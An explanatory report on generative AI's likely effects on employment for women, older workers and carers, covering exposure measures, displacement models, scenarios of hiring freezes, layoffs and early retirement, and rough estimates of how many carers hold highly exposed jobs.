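The gap between women's and men's exposure to generative AI depends on how researchers measure it. In March 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, reported that 29% of occupations dominated by women were exposed, against 16% of those dominated by men. At the highest levels of automation risk, the figures were 16% and 3%. These are shares of occupations, so they don't mean that 29% of women are at risk. Women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries the ILO analysed, according to the Manila Bulletin (2026). *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives shares of employment instead, and reports that 8.5% of women's jobs and 3.9% of men's are highly exposed in high-income countries.

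By contrast, *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, finds that the most exposed fifth of US workers is split almost evenly between men and women. Its measure counts any overlap between AI's abilities and those a job needs, so it includes many professional jobs that men hold. But 70% of the least exposed workers are men, which leaves women more exposed on average. Women therefore make up a large majority of the clerical workers whom AI might replace, but not of everyone whose work it might change.

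Older workers are slightly more likely than others to hold jobs exposed to AI. In *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025) used features such as face-to-face contact, responsibility for errors, and years of training to assess whether AI would help or replace the people in those jobs. Legal assistants and judges have similar exposure, for example, but the public is less likely to accept unsupervised AI in a judge's job. Among people with similar education, those aged 55 and over were more likely than younger workers to have jobs that AI would help, and less likely to have exposed jobs where it could replace them.

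However, older workers take longer to find a job when they lose one. In US data for 2010 to 2019, an unemployed male graduate aged 55 to 69 had an 18% chance of finding work each month, compared with 27% for one aged 21 to 34. At those rates, the average search lasts about 5.6 months for the older man and 3.7 months for the younger. An older graduate would have to be a third less likely to lose his job than a younger one to expect the same time out of work.

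Pizzinelli and Tavares's grouping depends on a judgement about which tasks people will let AI do alone, and that could change as AI improves. Older people are also less likely to have degrees, so their advantage is smaller when all workers are counted together.

### Does the past carry over?

Older people were slower to return to work after Dutch firms automated, and they still are after layoffs of every kind. Of the lessons from past waves, this one carries over best to AI because it doesn't depend on the technology. But most of the evidence comes from local layoffs that left other employers hiring as usual. Manning and colleagues warn that if AI affects several related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than a worker's own characteristics. A 58-year-old secretary would naturally apply for work as an office clerk or receptionist, and both occupations are highly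 exposed to AI.

The argument from obsolete skills is less certain. In the patent study by Kogan and colleagues, technology that helped workers with non-routine tasks still cost those over 35 nearly 2% of their earnings. Papanikolaou, a co-author, thinks AI could have a similar effect, with demand for an occupation growing while its current workers lose out to recruits who already have the new skills. But the study assumed that machines couldn't fully do non-routine work, which was true between 1980 and 2010. AI can now write, program and analyse data, so whether a task is routine no longer shows whether technology will replace the people who do it or help them.

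Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller note that earlier technologies mostly reached middle- and low-skilled jobs, while AI reaches white-collar ones. A displaced accountant usually has more savings than a displaced machine operator, but also more pay to lose. Employers could find long-serving white-collar workers more attractive to cut, since each departure saves more money. But US employers did not generally cut their best-paid staff first when labour-saving technology arrived, and Papanikolaou suggests that some may have chosen whom to lay off by seniority.

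The effect on an occupation also depends on how evenly AI affects its tasks. Suppose one tool cuts the time for all ten of a clerk's tasks by 30%, while another takes over only three of an adviser's ten tasks. Average exposure is the same, but the adviser can spend the freed time on the other seven tasks, whereas the clerk has no tasks that the tool doesn't speed up. Papanikolaou cites evidence that employment falls where exposure is spread across a job, and falls less where it is concentrated in a few tasks.

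So far, experience seems to have protected workers. Payroll records show no clear job losses among workers over 50 in exposed occupations, and Anthropic found no drop in hiring of people over 25 into those occupations. Lund and colleagues point out that exposure scores overpredict job loss where workers control how they do their work, as senior staff often do.

This protection may not last. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a theoretical model, predicts that junior jobs will decline first and senior jobs later, as firms build their experts' knowledge into AI systems. The timing in the model depends on how widely firms adopt AI, not on how capable the AI becomes. Payroll records up to 2026 look much as they would if the model were right, so they can't show whether experience will keep its value. A better test would compare people in the same occupation at different firms, because the model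 predicts more losses of senior jobs at firms that have captured more of their experts' knowledge.

### What speed could change

Generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did, and it keeps improving while people are still learning to use it. Manning and Aguirre used exposure scores from early 2023, and AI can now do much that it couldn't do then.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models the effect of speed alone. AI eventually takes over the same amount of work in both versions of the model, but adoption takes either 14.6 or 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90%. In the model, displaced workers need retraining before they can find new jobs, and the retraining system can handle at most 2.6% of the workforce a year.

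On the slow path, displacement peaks at that same 2.6% a year. The model's equations imply a peak of nearly 9% on the fast path. More people then wait for retraining, and those who complete it enter the remaining occupations at the same time, which lowers wages there. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% to 26%.

These figures depend on the assumed retraining capacity, and the model doesn't follow individuals as they age, so it can't show how much of the increase would fall on older people. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, gives a less alarming forecast. In its model, long-run unemployment would stay below 6.5% even if adoption costs fell by 90% or exposure rose ninefold, because workers would retrain. The two results are less opposed than they look, because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed.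 Many older workers could therefore leave the labor force without raising the unemployment rate much.

The speed of automation also affects whether a firm has to dismiss anyone. About 9% of established workers in the Dutch study's comparison group left each year. A unit that lost staff at that rate and hired nobody would shrink by more than a third in five years without a layoff. If new software halved the work within a year, a unit of 100 would lose 9 people through departures and still have 41 too many. Departures also slow when other employers stop hiring, as they have since 2022, which leaves the firm with more people to cut.

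### If employers stop hiring

People in their early twenties lose most if employers cut jobs by not replacing workers who leave, as German manufacturers did when they adopted robots. Older staff keep their jobs, but a 55-year-old who loses a job to a bankruptcy finds fewer openings.

When telephone exchanges were automated, young American women who could no longer become operators found other jobs, often as typists and secretaries. This is only partly reassuring, because secretarial work is now among the most exposed to AI, and today's young applicants may have to look beyond office work.

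Carers who already have a job would probably be safer in this scenario than in the others, particularly if they have negotiated their hours, but those who need to find a new one would be worse off. A man who resigns to nurse his father for a year may find no job when he returns, and a mother whose employer refuses shorter hours has fewer other jobs to move to.

### If employers eliminate existing jobs

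AI layoffs could reach workers of every age in the affected occupations. In the closest precedents, the switch to automatic telephone exchanges and automation at Dutch firms, older workers tended to lose more afterwards. Clerical workers with little capacity to adapt to job loss would be the most vulnerable, and most of them are women.

The loss can also last longest for people in mid-career. Pizzinelli and Tavares followed groups of American men by year of birth. Among those born between 1935 and 1944, who were 36 to 45 in 1980, manufacturing's share of jobs fell by more than 7 percentage points by 2000, while lower-paid industries' share rose by about 9 points. Men born between 1955 and 1964 moved mostly into better-paid industries. Automation wasn't the only reason manufacturing shrank, and the figures leave out men who had stopped working.

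Mid-career pay cuts can add up to large losses because they can last for decades. A 42-year-old whose pay falls by 10% until she retires at 67 loses two and a half years' pay, while a 60-year-old whose pay falls by 30% until the same age loses about two.

Carers could be more likely to lose their jobs if they hold many of the positions that employers cut, and more likely still if employers rank staff by output without adjusting for leave. Those who needed part-time work after losing their jobs would find less of it in exposed occupations.

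### If older workers leave early

In one scenario, people over 55 stop work sooner than they had planned, whether or not they are laid off. Older Americans who lacked computer skills did this in the 1980s and 1990s, and some Dutch workers drew early pensions after their firms automated. Most older workers now have basic computer skills, which Pizzinelli and Tavares think should make AI easier for them to learn. But they would still have fewer years to use what they learn than younger colleagues would.

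Caregiving could make displaced workers more likely to leave the workforce early. In Levy Yeyati's model, they leave when doing so becomes worth more to them than waiting for another job. The value of leaving includes benefits and free time, less the trouble of applying for support. A woman whose mother needs help every day has more use for that time, so she would leave sooner than a colleague with the same job prospects. Surveys might record her as retired even if she would have stayed in a job with suitable hours. Eldercare is most common at these ages, so this may affect carers of adults most, though no study has tested it.

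### How to tell which is happening

The most useful measure to watch is the layoff rate by age among people who already hold exposed jobs. Hiring falls in both of the first two scenarios, so a drop in hiring alone doesn't distinguish them.

| In exposed occupations | Hiring stops | Jobs are eliminated | Older workers leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs per 100 workers | Flat or falling | Rising | Flat |
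| New hires | Falling | Falling | Flat, or rising to replace leavers |
| People over 55 without work a year later | Little change | More, mostly looking for work | More, mostly not looking |

The evidence up to mid-2026 fits the first column best, since both hiring and separations have fallen. The rise in job exits among people over 55 fits less well, because about half of the extra exits were into unemployment. The rise may be an early sign of layoffs, or older people may have lost jobs for other reasons and found fewer openings.

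If layoffs rise, wages in people's next jobs would help to show why older workers lose out. *The Capability Transfer* suggests comparing people from the same occupation who lost their jobs in the same wave. If too many people are competing for too few jobs, they should all be paid less, whoever their last employer was. If AI systems have absorbed their expertise, pay should vary with how much of that expertise their former employers captured.

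### How far a forecast for carers can go

No published forecast of AI job loss appears to count carers. Even studies of the most vulnerable jobs break workers down only by sex and race. Women make up 83% of workers in the 15 most AI-vulnerable jobs, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families' *More Than 30 Percent of Workers in the Most AI-Vulnerable Jobs* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many of the workers, women or men, have caring duties.

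In the latest official counts, 50.4 million employed people were parents with a child under 18 at home, and 23.6 million gave eldercare. These counts imply that the 6.1 million workers in highly exposed jobs with low adaptive capacity include roughly 1.7 million mothers and 0.9 million people who give eldercare, if those workers are as likely to be carers as other workers of the same sex. Clerical workers may well be older than average, which would make the first estimate too high and the second too low.

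This estimates how many carers work in those jobs, but not how many will lose them. Suppose employers eliminate a fifth of the 6.1 million jobs, or 1.2 million. About 180,000 people who give eldercare would be displaced if they faced the same risk as their colleagues, and about 310,000 if their risk were twice as high. A forecast based on occupation, sex and parenthood would be the same in both cases, because sex is as poor a stand-in for caring here as in layoff records.

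Parenthood is more useful for predicting what happens after a layoff. The German records suggest that mothers would lose more than fathers, and mothers of children under three would lose most. The losses would probably differ in size in the United States, where public childcare is scarcer and many families get their health insurance through a job. The need for insurance might push some mothers back into full-time work sooner, while the cost of childcare might keep others at home. For people who look after adults, there is no estimate, even from abroad.
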